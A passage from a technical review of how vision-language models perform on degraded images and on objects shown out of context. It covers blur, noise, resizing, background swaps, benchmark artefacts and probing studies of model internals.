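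An experiment on reading text in images supports this. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) defines the severity of glass blur by how far the pixels move. A pilot study in the paper also adjusted 18 kinds of damage until each changed the picture by the same amount on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. With severity matched this way, glass blur was no longer unusual, as accuracy rose in a third of the steps from one level to the next, close to the 30% average for all 18 kinds.

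The pilot also offers a cleaner test of the claim that looks are a poor guide to harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone's severity labels. At the same four perceptual distances, the average share of clean accuracy lost was:

| Damage | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Darkening | 6% |
| Frost | 2% |

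The pilot used only 100 questions and six models, so its figures are rough. All the questions also involved text, which blur and pixelation destroy first. But a range from 2% to 46% is far too wide to be due to chance. The central finding of Saxena and colleagues still holds, though glass blur is a poor example of it.

### Enlarged and upside-down pictures

Enlarging pictures by a factor of six caused the largest losses, lowering every model's MMBench score by 26 to 34 points. These losses are also the hardest to interpret, because enlargement discards nothing and InternVL routinely enlarges small pictures to fill its tiles. Shrinking pictures to a scale of 0.15, which discards most of their pixels, lowered scores by only about 5 to 10 points, depending on the model family.

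Saxena and colleagues attribute the losses from enlarging pictures to artefacts of interpolation, the process that fills in new pixels between the old ones. The losses could also arise if their program crops the enlarged picture back to its original dimensions, which at a factor of six would leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene. The average losses at factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 were 3.2, 15.7 and 30.7 points, roughly what a narrowing view would produce. The published settings include the factors but nothing about cropping, so this remains a guess. Saxena and colleagues warn that routine resizing software could cause such failures, but if their program did crop the pictures, the result is evidence about missing content, and routine resizing may be fairly safe.

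Flipping a picture raises a different problem, because it can change the right answer while the question and answer key stay the same. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, a mirror image puts it on the right, and a model that describes the new picture correctly is marked wrong. Colour inversion causes the same problem for questions about colour. The two MMBench categories with the largest average losses, image style and attribute comparison (5.3 points each), are both ones where the damage can change the right answer. Some of the 10.3-point loss from vertical flipping probably reflects real difficulty, since people do upload upside-down photographs and models do struggle with them, but it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the answer key.

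One safeguard is to have people check the damaged material. For *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers examined 19,944 damaged images, videos and sound clips and kept the 16,049 that a person could still interpret. They rejected about a fifth, which suggests that unreviewed tests include a fair number of questions nobody could answer.

### Noise, resolution and compression

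Results on noise seem to conflict. Saxena and colleagues found that mild Gaussian noise made no difference on MMBench. Kang and colleagues tested 14 models that accept sound as well as images, using 273 questions about pictures and videos, and found that noise did more harm than any other visual damage. At the heaviest setting, noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 10.6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 15.6. Low resolution and defocus blur changed both models' scores by less than a point.

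The strength of the noise probably explains most of the disagreement. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) increased the noise in steps. They connected GLM-5.3, a very large language model with no vision of its own, to an existing vision encoder through a small trained projector. In the table, noise strength is the standard deviation on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

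| Noise strength | Change in MMMU-Pro accuracy (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +1.7 | 1,730 |
| 0.05 | +1.9 | 1,730 |
| 0.10 | +0.4 | 1,730 |
| 0.25 | −5.6 | 180 |
| 0.50 | −9.4 | 180 |
| 1.00 | −21.4 | 1,550 |

The small gains at the top could be due to chance. Saxena and colleagues tested Gaussian noise only up to a strength of 0.10, which is below the level at which GLM-5.3 began to lose accuracy. At a strength of 1.00, GLM-5.3 scored 41.3%, against 41.9% with no image at all, so the images no longer improved its accuracy.

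The results for brightness followed a similar curve. Making images up to three times brighter had no clear effect, but scores fell by 11.7 points at six times the original brightness and by 17.5 points at twelve times. Lee and colleagues chose the two harshest conditions using 180 questions and measured the losses on the other 1,550, so picking the worst settings did not bias the measured losses.

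Low resolution appears to do little harm when questions are about what a scene contains. Models lost almost no performance in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, though this may slightly understate the effect because they could also use the soundtrack. Low resolution is more harmful when models have to read text. Pixelation did the most damage in the pilot by Cheng and colleagues, who dropped it from their main test because it made characters unreadable even at moderate levels.

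In the low-resolution tests by Pathak and colleagues, larger models were more robust, and the quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models that were fine-tuned or designed for higher resolution were less robust. A model built to exploit fine detail may therefore be a poor choice for thumbnails. However, these tests used models that only match pictures to labels, so the pattern may not hold for VLMs.

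JPEG compression barely affected average MMBench scores, but models can be highly sensitive to it when a question refers to a small marker drawn on the picture, such as a coloured dot. These results can both be true because most MMBench questions concern things much larger than the blocks that JPEG compression smears, whereas a small dot may cover only a few of them. Some individual MMBench answers did change. Compression turned 4.3% of Gemma's answers from right to wrong, compared with 0.8% to 2.3% for the other models.

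### Text, charts and reasoning

In their main test, Cheng and colleagues gave 18 systems 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning, with the images damaged in five ways at three levels of severity. In its worst condition, the average system kept 83% of its clean accuracy on documents, receipts and street signs, but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Much of the gap came from colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of an image apart by a few pixels. At the strongest level of colour shift, several systems lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts and diagrams.

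The next table converts their results for charts, tables and diagrams into accuracy.

| Model | Clean images | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 78.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard version | 49.4% | 31.2% |

The reasoning version of Qwen, which works through a problem before it answers, scored highest on clean images but below both commercial models in the worst condition. It still scored far higher than the standard version, so it is the better choice of the two for damaged charts, even though both lose about the same share of their accuracy.

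Saxena and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern on MMMU-Pro. Subtracting their reported losses from the clean scores gives the following results.

| Qwen3-VL model | Clean images | Average over 133 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 31.5% | 32.0% | 24.1% |
| 4B, reasoning version | 43.5% | 41.0% | 24.4% |
| 8B, direct answer | 35.2% | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| 8B, reasoning version | 50.0% | 46.2% | 26.9% |

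Reasoning helps under typical damage, but in the worst setting a lead of 12 to 15 points almost disappears. Both reasoning models then score close to what the direct models score with no image (24.4% and 23.8%). Reasoning needs facts to start from, so the extra steps add little when the picture no longer supplies them. However, the worst setting for both reasoning models was enlargement, so if the program did crop the pictures, this result also reflects missing content.

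Telling a standard model to think step by step was less reliable. On MMBench, it slightly lowered both Qwen models' clean accuracy and increased their average drop from image damage, from 1.9 to 2.5 points for the smaller model and from 2.5 to 3.2 for the larger. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a similar prompt raised three open models' clean accuracy on documents by 17 to 30 points. But on charts and diagrams, it did not consistently help them keep their clean accuracy in the worst condition.

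### The visual-quality paradox

Xing and colleagues argue that damaging an image can even improve a model's accuracy, which they call the visual-quality paradox. They added noise, blur, snow and fog to the images in several standard question sets and found that some scores rose. They suggest that damage can make a model focus on the parts of the image that matter.

The clearest gains were on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about figures and diagrams. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, scored 1.1 points higher on average with damaged images. The study's results for other models show that the effect is limited.

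| MathVista accuracy (%) | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 44.0 | 41.6 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 41.6 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 45.2 | 42.0 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 |
| VLM-R1 | 63.1 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 53.3 |

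Only the two weakest models gained any accuracy when the images were damaged. The four models that scored above 40% on clean images lost accuracy under all four kinds of damage. A model that gets fewer than a quarter of the questions right probably uses little information from the figures, so damaging them can't lower its score much, and the score can move in either direction.

LLaVA-1.5's gain could easily be due to chance. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so a score of 23.3% has a standard error of 1.3 points. The five damaged versions are also all compared with the same clean score, so they aren't five separate confirmations. The other example Xing and colleagues highlight is a 0.35-point gain for LLaVA-1.6 on ScienceQA, or about seven questions in 2,000. LLaVA-1.6 also gained 3.3 points on MathVista with noise and 4.2 with fog. Those gains are harder to dismiss as chance,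 but they are the largest among several dozen comparisons.

The fog results need particular caution. For both Phi models, the scores with fog are identical to the clean scores in every category of two question sets, so the program probably never added fog to those images. The paper also doesn't list its severity settings, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

The paradox does not appear when a question depends on fine detail. TextVQA's questions are about writing in photographs, and all four models tested on it lost accuracy under every kind of damage. Defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 77.9% to 54.2%. Even within MathVista, the effect of damage depends on the type of question. Defocus blur lowered Phi-3-Vision's accuracy on questions about charts and other figures from 57.6% to 26.8%, but its accuracy on geometry problems stayed at about 42%. This may be because the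 text of a geometry problem often repeats what the diagram shows.

A few weak models may do slightly better with some damaged images, but the study gives no reason to blur a picture before showing it to a capable model. It provides stronger evidence that image quality matters more when the answer depends more on detail.

### Which models these results cover

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The most recent models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI. R-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, grouped 33 kinds of image damage by where they arise between the camera and the model. The 20 models it covered are now obsolete, so it is mainly of historical interest.

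Evidence on Claude is especially thin. *BRUCE* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.7 in a test on damaged images from science exams, but Claude scored 0% on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions even with clean images. Guessing alone should get some of these right, so a fault in how the test collected or scored the answers is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the questions, which *BRUCE* gives as the cause. The comparison with other models is therefore hard to trust.

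Newer models may well be more robust. Gemini 3 Flash kept at least 86% of its clean accuracy in every condition that Cheng and colleagues tried, more than any open model kept on charts and diagrams. But in Kang and colleagues' experiment, heavy noise reduced accuracy slightly more for Gemini 3.5 Flash than for Gemini 3 Flash, although a difference of 2.5 points on 273 questions could be chance. These results are therefore a weak basis for predicting exact losses in GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The finding that blurred or pixelated text lowers accuracy is the most likely to carry over, since no model can read letters that are no longer in the picture.

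### Artificial and real damage

With a clean copy of every image as a control, researchers can attribute a fall in accuracy to the damage, as long as the damage didn't also change the right answer. They can increase the damage gradually, as Lee and colleagues did, and find roughly where a model starts to fail. Researchers can rarely do either with real photographs, because nobody has a perfect copy of the same shot.

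Flaws in real photographs tend to occur together. Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of flaws on GPT-5.1 and found that pixelation and snow together lowered its score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate losses. Other pairs lowered it by less than their sum. Tests of one flaw at a time can therefore underestimate or overestimate the loss on a photograph that has several. Cheng and colleagues state that they aren't trying to simulate real-world damage, and they chose their five types of damage partly because these lowered scores and showed clear differences between models. Their average losses therefore don't estimate what an ordinary user would see.

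Simulated flaws can also be much milder than real ones. To darken an image, a program typically multiplies every pixel by a number such as 0.1, which makes the letters on a soup label faint but leaves their edges sharp. A phone in a dark kitchen collects less light, so its photograph is noisy. It may also use a longer exposure, which blurs the label if the person's hand moves. The small loss in performance from artificial darkening is therefore weak evidence of how models handle such photographs.

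## Experiments that change the background or scene

Other experiments keep the object sharp but place it in an unexpected scene. Models' accuracy at naming the object then drops, usually by 10 to 15 percentage points in the better-controlled comparisons. The drop can be much larger when the object is also degraded, because a model that can't make out an object tends to name something that suits the scene.

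### Ways to change the surroundings

Every method of changing an object's context also changes something else, so each one needs its own control.

| Method | What else changes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the object onto another background | Cut edges, lighting, scale | Paste it onto a different background that suits it |
| Paint a new object into the scene with an image generator | Traces of the painting; how easy the object is to name | Paint in an object of the original kind; compare new objects that do and don't fit |
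| Photograph real objects in odd places | How easy the object is to name | Photograph the same objects where they belong |
| Mask the surroundings | The blank area shows where to look | Use several kinds of plain background |
| Ask about a different object in the same picture | The object's size and visibility | Compare objects of similar size |

### ImageNet-9 and graded backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used test of how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. A program cuts out each object and pastes it onto a background from another photograph. In the Mixed-Same version, the background comes from the same class, so an insect might appear on a leaf from another insect photograph. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class.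 Both versions have cut edges and mismatched lighting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, mostly reflects the misleading background.

ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell by 14 points even on Mixed-Same, the control, where the new background suited the object. Without that control, the whole 20-point drop on Mixed-Rand would have appeared to come from unsuitable backgrounds.

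The background gap was 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Backgrounds also carry useful information. Classifiers that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where the background usually helps.

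In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three vision encoders that differed only in their training method. Two used established ways of matching images to captions, and the third used the paper's new method, also called LeVLJEPA.

| Training method | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE (used for CLIP) | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.10 |
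| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.26 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to backgrounds because it lost the least accuracy relative to the original images. But its background gap was no smaller than SigLIP's. Its advantage is that it handles pasted pictures of either kind better. All three encoders still lost 11 or 12 points to misleading backgrounds, and many VLMs rely on encoders of this type.

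ImageNet-9 treats a background as either right or wrong. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the effect of increasing mismatch. They erased the objects from 1,137 photographs and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure mismatch, they used the vector that a trained classifier stores for each class. The distance between classes i and j is

D = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two vectors. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

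Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between object and background increased in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. Most of the models were classifiers, but CLIP, which learned from captions, showed the same decline. On some backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance instead. These were more often human environments than nature scenes, perhaps because a forest creates stronger expectations than a cluttered room.

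The steady decline also depended on how Bersch and colleagues measured distance. The curves had different shapes when they used the meanings of class names or a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts. An object can therefore be a poor fit by one measure but not by another. This matters for the next experiment, which defines fit by words.

### Objects that do not belong

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs directly. They took photographs of everyday scenes, erased one object from each and had an image generator paint another of similar real-world size in its place. They chose each new object by how closely its name was related to the scene's name. They might replace a laptop in an office with another laptop, something else that belongs in an office, or something that clearly doesn't. A VLM then checked that the new object was recognizable.

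The collection contains 18,395 images:

- 1,862 original photographs, and the same scenes with the object erased
- 1,848 scenes with a new object of the same kind as the original
- 1,771 scenes with a different object that fits well
- 5,572 with a medium fit and 5,480 with a poor fit

The researchers gave six open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) the object's coordinates and asked them to name it. Average accuracy was about 0.8 for original objects, 0.5 for new objects that fitted the scene well and 0.4 for those that fitted it poorly. Models did slightly better on repainted objects of the original kind than on the originals, so the repainting itself did little to lower accuracy.

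The difference in scores between new objects that suit the scene and those that don't, about 0.1, is a better estimate of the effect of context than the full fall from 0.8 to 0.4. About three-quarters of that fall appears even when the new object suits the scene. The original objects are common things such as laptops and chairs, while the replacements come from a much larger catalogue and are probably harder to name. The scoring is also strict, with "bus" counting as a wrong answer for a car.

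For LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the only model with exact published figures, that difference was 14 points. It may still be slightly too large, since the researchers chose the well-fitting objects partly for their similarity to the original. But the difference was almost the same in real photographs from the VISIONS collection, for which people placed actual objects in rooms. The model named 38% of the objects that belonged there and 23% of those that didn't.

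### When the object is also degraded

Merlo and colleagues then added random noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole image. Across the six models, moderate noise on the object cut accuracy from about 0.8 to 0.5 for the originals and from about 0.4 to nearly zero for poorly fitting objects. The table gives the results for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B with moderate noise.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Noise on surroundings | Noise on object | Noise on whole image |
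|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original object | 83.7 | 88.9 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| New object, same kind | 85.5 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 58.2 |
| New object, good fit | 51.8 | 52.1 | 15.4 | 24.2 |
| New object, medium fit | 38.3 | 38.7 | 9.9 | 15.2 |
| New object, poor fit | 37.6 | 37.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 |

With noise on the object, the model kept 53% of its clean accuracy for original objects, 30% for new objects that fitted the scene well and 11% for new objects that fitted it poorly. The drop from 53% to 30% could arise because the new objects are harder to name. The drop from 30% to 11% is more likely to come from the scene, since both groups are new objects.

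The last row is a more direct sign that the scene misled the model. Accuracy rose from 4.2% when noise covered only the object to 9.7% when it also covered the surroundings, presumably because the scene no longer biased the model so strongly toward a wrong answer.

However, accuracy also rose in every other row, including the one for original objects, which the clear scene should have helped. One possible reason is that a noisy rectangle in a clean photograph is itself confusing, since the model might mistake it for a screen or a patterned surface.

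The photographs in VISIONS give clearer evidence that the scene helps with expected objects. Every count in the published results is a multiple of 26, so each picture probably entered the table 26 times. Dividing by 26 leaves 330 pictures of each type. Under the strongest noise, the number of objects named correctly was:

| 330 pictures of each type | Noise on object only | Noise on whole image |
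|---|---|---|
| Object belongs in the scene | 24 | 3 |
| Object does not belong | 2 | 4 |

A clear scene raised the number of correct answers for expected objects from 3 to 24, a difference too large to be chance, but gave no such help with unexpected objects. The numbers are small and come from a single small model, but they show how a model that guesses from the scene can seem resistant to noise.

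A model that seems to withstand blur may therefore be guessing from the scene. Suppose a blurry photo shows a bottle on a kitchen counter. The guess "cooking oil" will often be right, but it is dangerous if the bottle holds drain cleaner. A model can score well on a test of ordinary photographs by guessing this way, because the test rarely includes such exceptions.

### Adaptive use of context

Merlo and colleagues describe this behaviour more favourably, as an adaptive use of context. The model's answers mostly followed the object when it was clear, but when noise hid it, the correct answers were closer in meaning to the scene.

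There is a good argument for answering this way. If the pixels inside the object's outline depend only on the object, then

P(object | pixels, scene) ∝ P(pixels | object) × P(object | scene)

As noise increases, the pixels become almost equally likely whatever the object is, so the model's prior probability for each object determines the answer. No other strategy would be right more often, provided those probabilities match how often the objects appear in the scenes the model is given.

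But a strategy that is best on average still fails on most unexpected objects. The shift in correct answers towards objects that fit the scene doesn't show that the model can detect when the scene is a reliable guide, because guesses based on the scene are correct only when the object happens to fit. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model can detect that it is guessing, since the prompt allowed only the object's name, with no room to express doubt, and the experiment didn't measure confidence.

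The images with the object erased could be a useful control. Asking models to name the missing object would show how often they can answer correctly from the scene alone, much as a no-image test measures the language prior.

When the object was clear, its surroundings had little effect on this model. Adding noise to the surroundings did not change accuracy for poorly fitting objects and raised it by 5 points for the original objects, perhaps because the one clean area marked the object's location. Across all six models, however, accuracy for poorly fitting objects rose somewhat as the surroundings became noisier.

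### Masked surroundings and human viewers

Removing the background had opposite effects on two models tested by Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*. They showed the models 2,392 objects, both in their full scenes and alone on grey. Without the background, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy at identifying the object rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL3.5-14B's fell from 91% to 76%. Vilas and colleagues conclude that backgrounds distract the first model and help the second.

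The answer options may explain part of InternVL's drop in accuracy. Each question offered the correct object and seven others, one typical of each of the other scene types. A model that recognized a kitchen could therefore pick the only kitchen object without recognizing the object itself, and InternVL recognized 97% of the full scenes. Masking the background removed that clue. Offering eight objects typical of the same scene, such as eight kitchen objects, would better test whether the background helps a model recognize an object.

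The study also compares the models with published results on people. When shown a single object on a grey background, the models picked the right scene out of eight 59% and 53% of the time, and distinguished indoors from outdoors 94% and 85% of the time. People also find the indoor/outdoor question easier. For both people and models, an object is a better clue to the exact scene when it is large, common in that type of scene and rare elsewhere.

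Merlo and colleagues also report similarities between their model's attention and human eye movements. These similarities suggest that models learn associations much like ours, but neither study measured how accurately people name the same noisy objects. We therefore don't know whether people's accuracy on the poorly fitting objects would also fall from 40% to almost zero.

### The same picture with a different question

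Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, created a mismatch without altering the picture. They took 50 easy questions about whether an object was present and changed the object each one asked about. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. For a field with a cow, they asked about a sheep that wasn't there. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones. F1 combines missed objects and false alarms into one score, and random answers would get about 50 here.

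The 40-point fall is probably much larger than the effect of context alone. Li and colleagues attribute all of it to context because the images are identical, but the objects in question differ, and the team picked the new ones by hand. A vehicle beside a baseball field may be small and partly hidden, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck.

The full ORIC-Bench test has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. The "yes" questions ask about smaller objects that GPT-5 predicted would be absent when given only the names of the larger objects in the picture. The "no" questions ask about absent objects that CLIP chose because they seemed to belong. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on ORIC-Bench and 88.6 on POPE, an older test of the same kind. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6 and 88.0.

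ORIC-Bench contains more small objects than POPE, but this explains little of the difference. The share of present objects that GPT-5 found was about 16 percentage points lower on ORIC-Bench, based on its published results weighted by object size. If its accuracy for each object size had been the same on both benchmarks, the share would have been only 3 points lower.

Li and colleagues also ran a version with randomly chosen objects, which gives a better baseline than POPE. Compared with that version, GPT-5's rate of finding objects that were present was 10 points lower when the objects were unexpected, and its rate of correctly rejecting absent objects was 12 points lower when they were plausible. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drops were 9 and 13 points. The test may be slightly harder for GPT-5 than for other models because GPT-5 helped choose the unexpected objects.

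Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions raised its score to 82.8. Most of the gain came from rejecting absent objects that would fit the scene, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. Accuracy on unexpected objects that were present rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

### Position, size, direction and context

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on pictures of objects and arrows at different positions, sizes and angles, on plain and scenic backgrounds.

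LLaVA, the model studied most closely, became less accurate as the object shrank to about 1% of the picture, and its accuracy stayed at that low level for smaller objects. Unexpectedly, several models read the direction of an arrow better when it was away from the centre of the picture. InternVL, for example, was right 30.3% of the time there, compared with 21.6% in the middle.

The results on context are much harder to use. One of the paper's main measures of robustness is one minus the standard deviation of accuracy across variations, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score. Phi-3-Vision correctly named only 1.8% of objects across different backgrounds, but its overall robustness was 100%. The table also probably contains an error. For 13 of the 21 models, accuracy across backgrounds and accuracy across angles are identical to one decimal place on both the object and arrow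 tasks, which would almost never happen in separate experiments.

Fan and colleagues' test of altered text is more informative about how blur and context interact. They replaced some letters in fluent text with wrong ones, blurred the result and asked models to report what was printed. The scores appear to be error rates against two versions of the text, the printed one and the one that makes sense. If so, a lower score means the model's answer was closer to the version used for comparison.

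| Blur | GPT-4o, printed text | GPT-4o, sensible text | Qwen2-VL, printed text | Qwen2-VL, sensible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Second level | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Third level | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Highest | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

At the lowest blur level, both models' answers were closer to the printed letters than to the sensible text. By the third level, both were closer to the sensible text, and GPT-4o's error against that text had barely changed. Its answers therefore still read like fluent, correct text even though they no longer matched what was printed.

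## Studies of what happens inside the models

Accuracy tests measure how much a damaged image or an odd background harms a model, but not where in the model the information disappears. To find out, some researchers read the model's internal values and check what they contain or what they vary with, which gives correlations. Others change those values and see whether the model's answer changes too. Only the second method can show that the answer depends on the values, but most published explanations rest on correlations.

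### Accuracy at each stage

*Response Wide Shut?* compares the vision encoder, the projector and the language model's response in models from 2023 and 2024. At each stage, it averages a picture's vectors and trains a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to name the object from that average. It also scores the models' written answers. The table gives accuracy on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with and without added noise, blur or snow.

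| Clean → damaged (%) | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Response probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

In both LLaVA models, the loss is already present in the encoder and hardly grows after that. The paper concludes that the response is the most robust stage, but this is partly because the models had fewer right answers to lose at that stage. BLIP-2's written answers lost no accuracy, but only 38% were right to begin with. InstructBLIP doesn't fit the conclusion, since its response probe lost 4.5 points and its encoder probe only 2.7.

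The paper also calls the projector the least robust stage, and suggests that the BLIP models' more elaborate projector makes them more stable. The evidence for both claims is weak. In all four models, the projector adds at most 0.8 points to the encoder's loss, and it adds as much in BLIP-2 as in LLaVA-NEXT. The BLIP models' advantage already appears in the encoder.

A model can lose fine distinctions after encoding an image, even a clean one. Probes identified 90% of dog breeds from LLaVA-NEXT's encoder and 87% from its projector, but only 31% of its written answers were right. The researchers blame the training data, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples were about dog breeds. If they are right, a sharper photograph would do little to help this model name a breed.

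### What the probes miss

A probe that averages a picture's vectors discards their positions, so it can miss information that the language model uses. LLaVA-1.5-13B was correct 74% of the time when asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, while the probe on its encoder scored 50.5%. A language model without the image did no better than guessing, which gives 25%. Since LLaVA's language model receives the picture only through the encoder, the information behind its correct answers must have been in the encoder's output, although *Response Wide Shut?* concludes that the encoder loses spatial information.

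The same problem affects the results on backgrounds. The next table gives LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy at naming objects in pictures from COCO, another photograph collection.

| Accuracy (%) | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 77.5 | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| Background blurred | 87.8 | 87.5 | 74.2 |
| Outlines only | 62.0 | 60.1 | 52.4 |
| Picture cut into 16 pieces and shuffled | 73.5 | 70.1 | 65.2 |

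Blurring the background raised the encoder probe's accuracy by 10 points and the written answers' by 7. With a plain black or white background, the gains were about 11 and 5 points. The researchers take the smaller gain in the answers as a sign that the model loses information when it responds. However, a plain background removes distracting patches from the average the probe uses, which helps the probe more than it helps a language model that can read each patch separately.

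Backgrounds helped when the object was unclear. When the researchers replaced the object with a silhouette, InstructBLIP named 42% of objects correctly against the original background but only 19% against a white one.

A separate vision network is a poor guide to what happens inside a VLM. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) compared VLMs with networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Severe darkness cut one network's score from 0.77 to 0.26. Of the objects Qwen2-VL mentioned, the share that weren't in the image rose only from 12% to 15%. The VLM never used the other network's output, so the comparison shows that the two systems fail differently but doesn't show where the VLM loses information.

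### Putting clean signals back

The strongest evidence comes from activation patching. Researchers run a model on a clean image and a damaged one, copy some internal values from the clean run into the damaged run, and check whether this restores the right answer.

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Ovis2. Severe image damage lowered the models' accuracy on 765 questions about real scenes by 8 to 12 points. When the researchers moved every token in one encoder layer part of the way back to its value for the clean image, accuracy recovered in proportion to the size of the move.

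Full recovery at the end is guaranteed, because from that layer on the model computes exactly what it would for a clean image. The steady improvement before that is more informative, because it suggests that even partly repairing the encoder's output would help.

They also restored the encoder's components one at a time. No component recovered more than about half of the loss, except one next to the projector in Ovis2. The most important component was in a different place in each model.

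Next, they tried a correction that was the same for every image. It shifted and rescaled the damaged vectors so that their average and spread matched those of clean images. Applied to the projector's output, this restored most of a probe's lost accuracy but none of the model's own. To explain why, they split the change that damage causes in the token at position t of image i into four parts:

δᵢₜ = μ + (μₜ − μ) + (mᵢ − μ) + rᵢₜ

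Here μ is the average change over all tokens and images, μₜ is the average at position t, and mᵢ is the average within image i. The remainder, rᵢₜ, differs from token to token within an image, and it was the largest part in every layer. The remainders add up to zero within each image, so a probe that averages the tokens can't detect them. The language model receives the individual tokens, so it is exposed to all of this damage. The probes in *Response Wide Shut?* also average the tokens, so they may understate how much damage the encoder passes on.

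Two patching studies appear to disagree about where the language model holds information from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with noise in Qwen3-VL-4B, then restored only the text tokens, in every layer. The model again answered correctly in 82% of recognition tasks and about 95% of tasks on location and spatial relations. But in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which covers nine models and uses images that conflict with expectations, patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

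The results are compatible if information moves gradually from the image tokens to the text tokens. Restoring the text tokens in every layer supplies all the information they would have received, whereas the second experiment patched only a single layer. Neither study used moderately damaged images, so they provide little evidence about blur or ordinary noise.

### Patch patterns and frequencies

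Slight spatial distortion may do so much harm because it disturbs the patterns an encoder has learned to recognize within image patches. Saxena and colleagues connect their results to earlier work on patch-based encoders, but they don't test this explanation.

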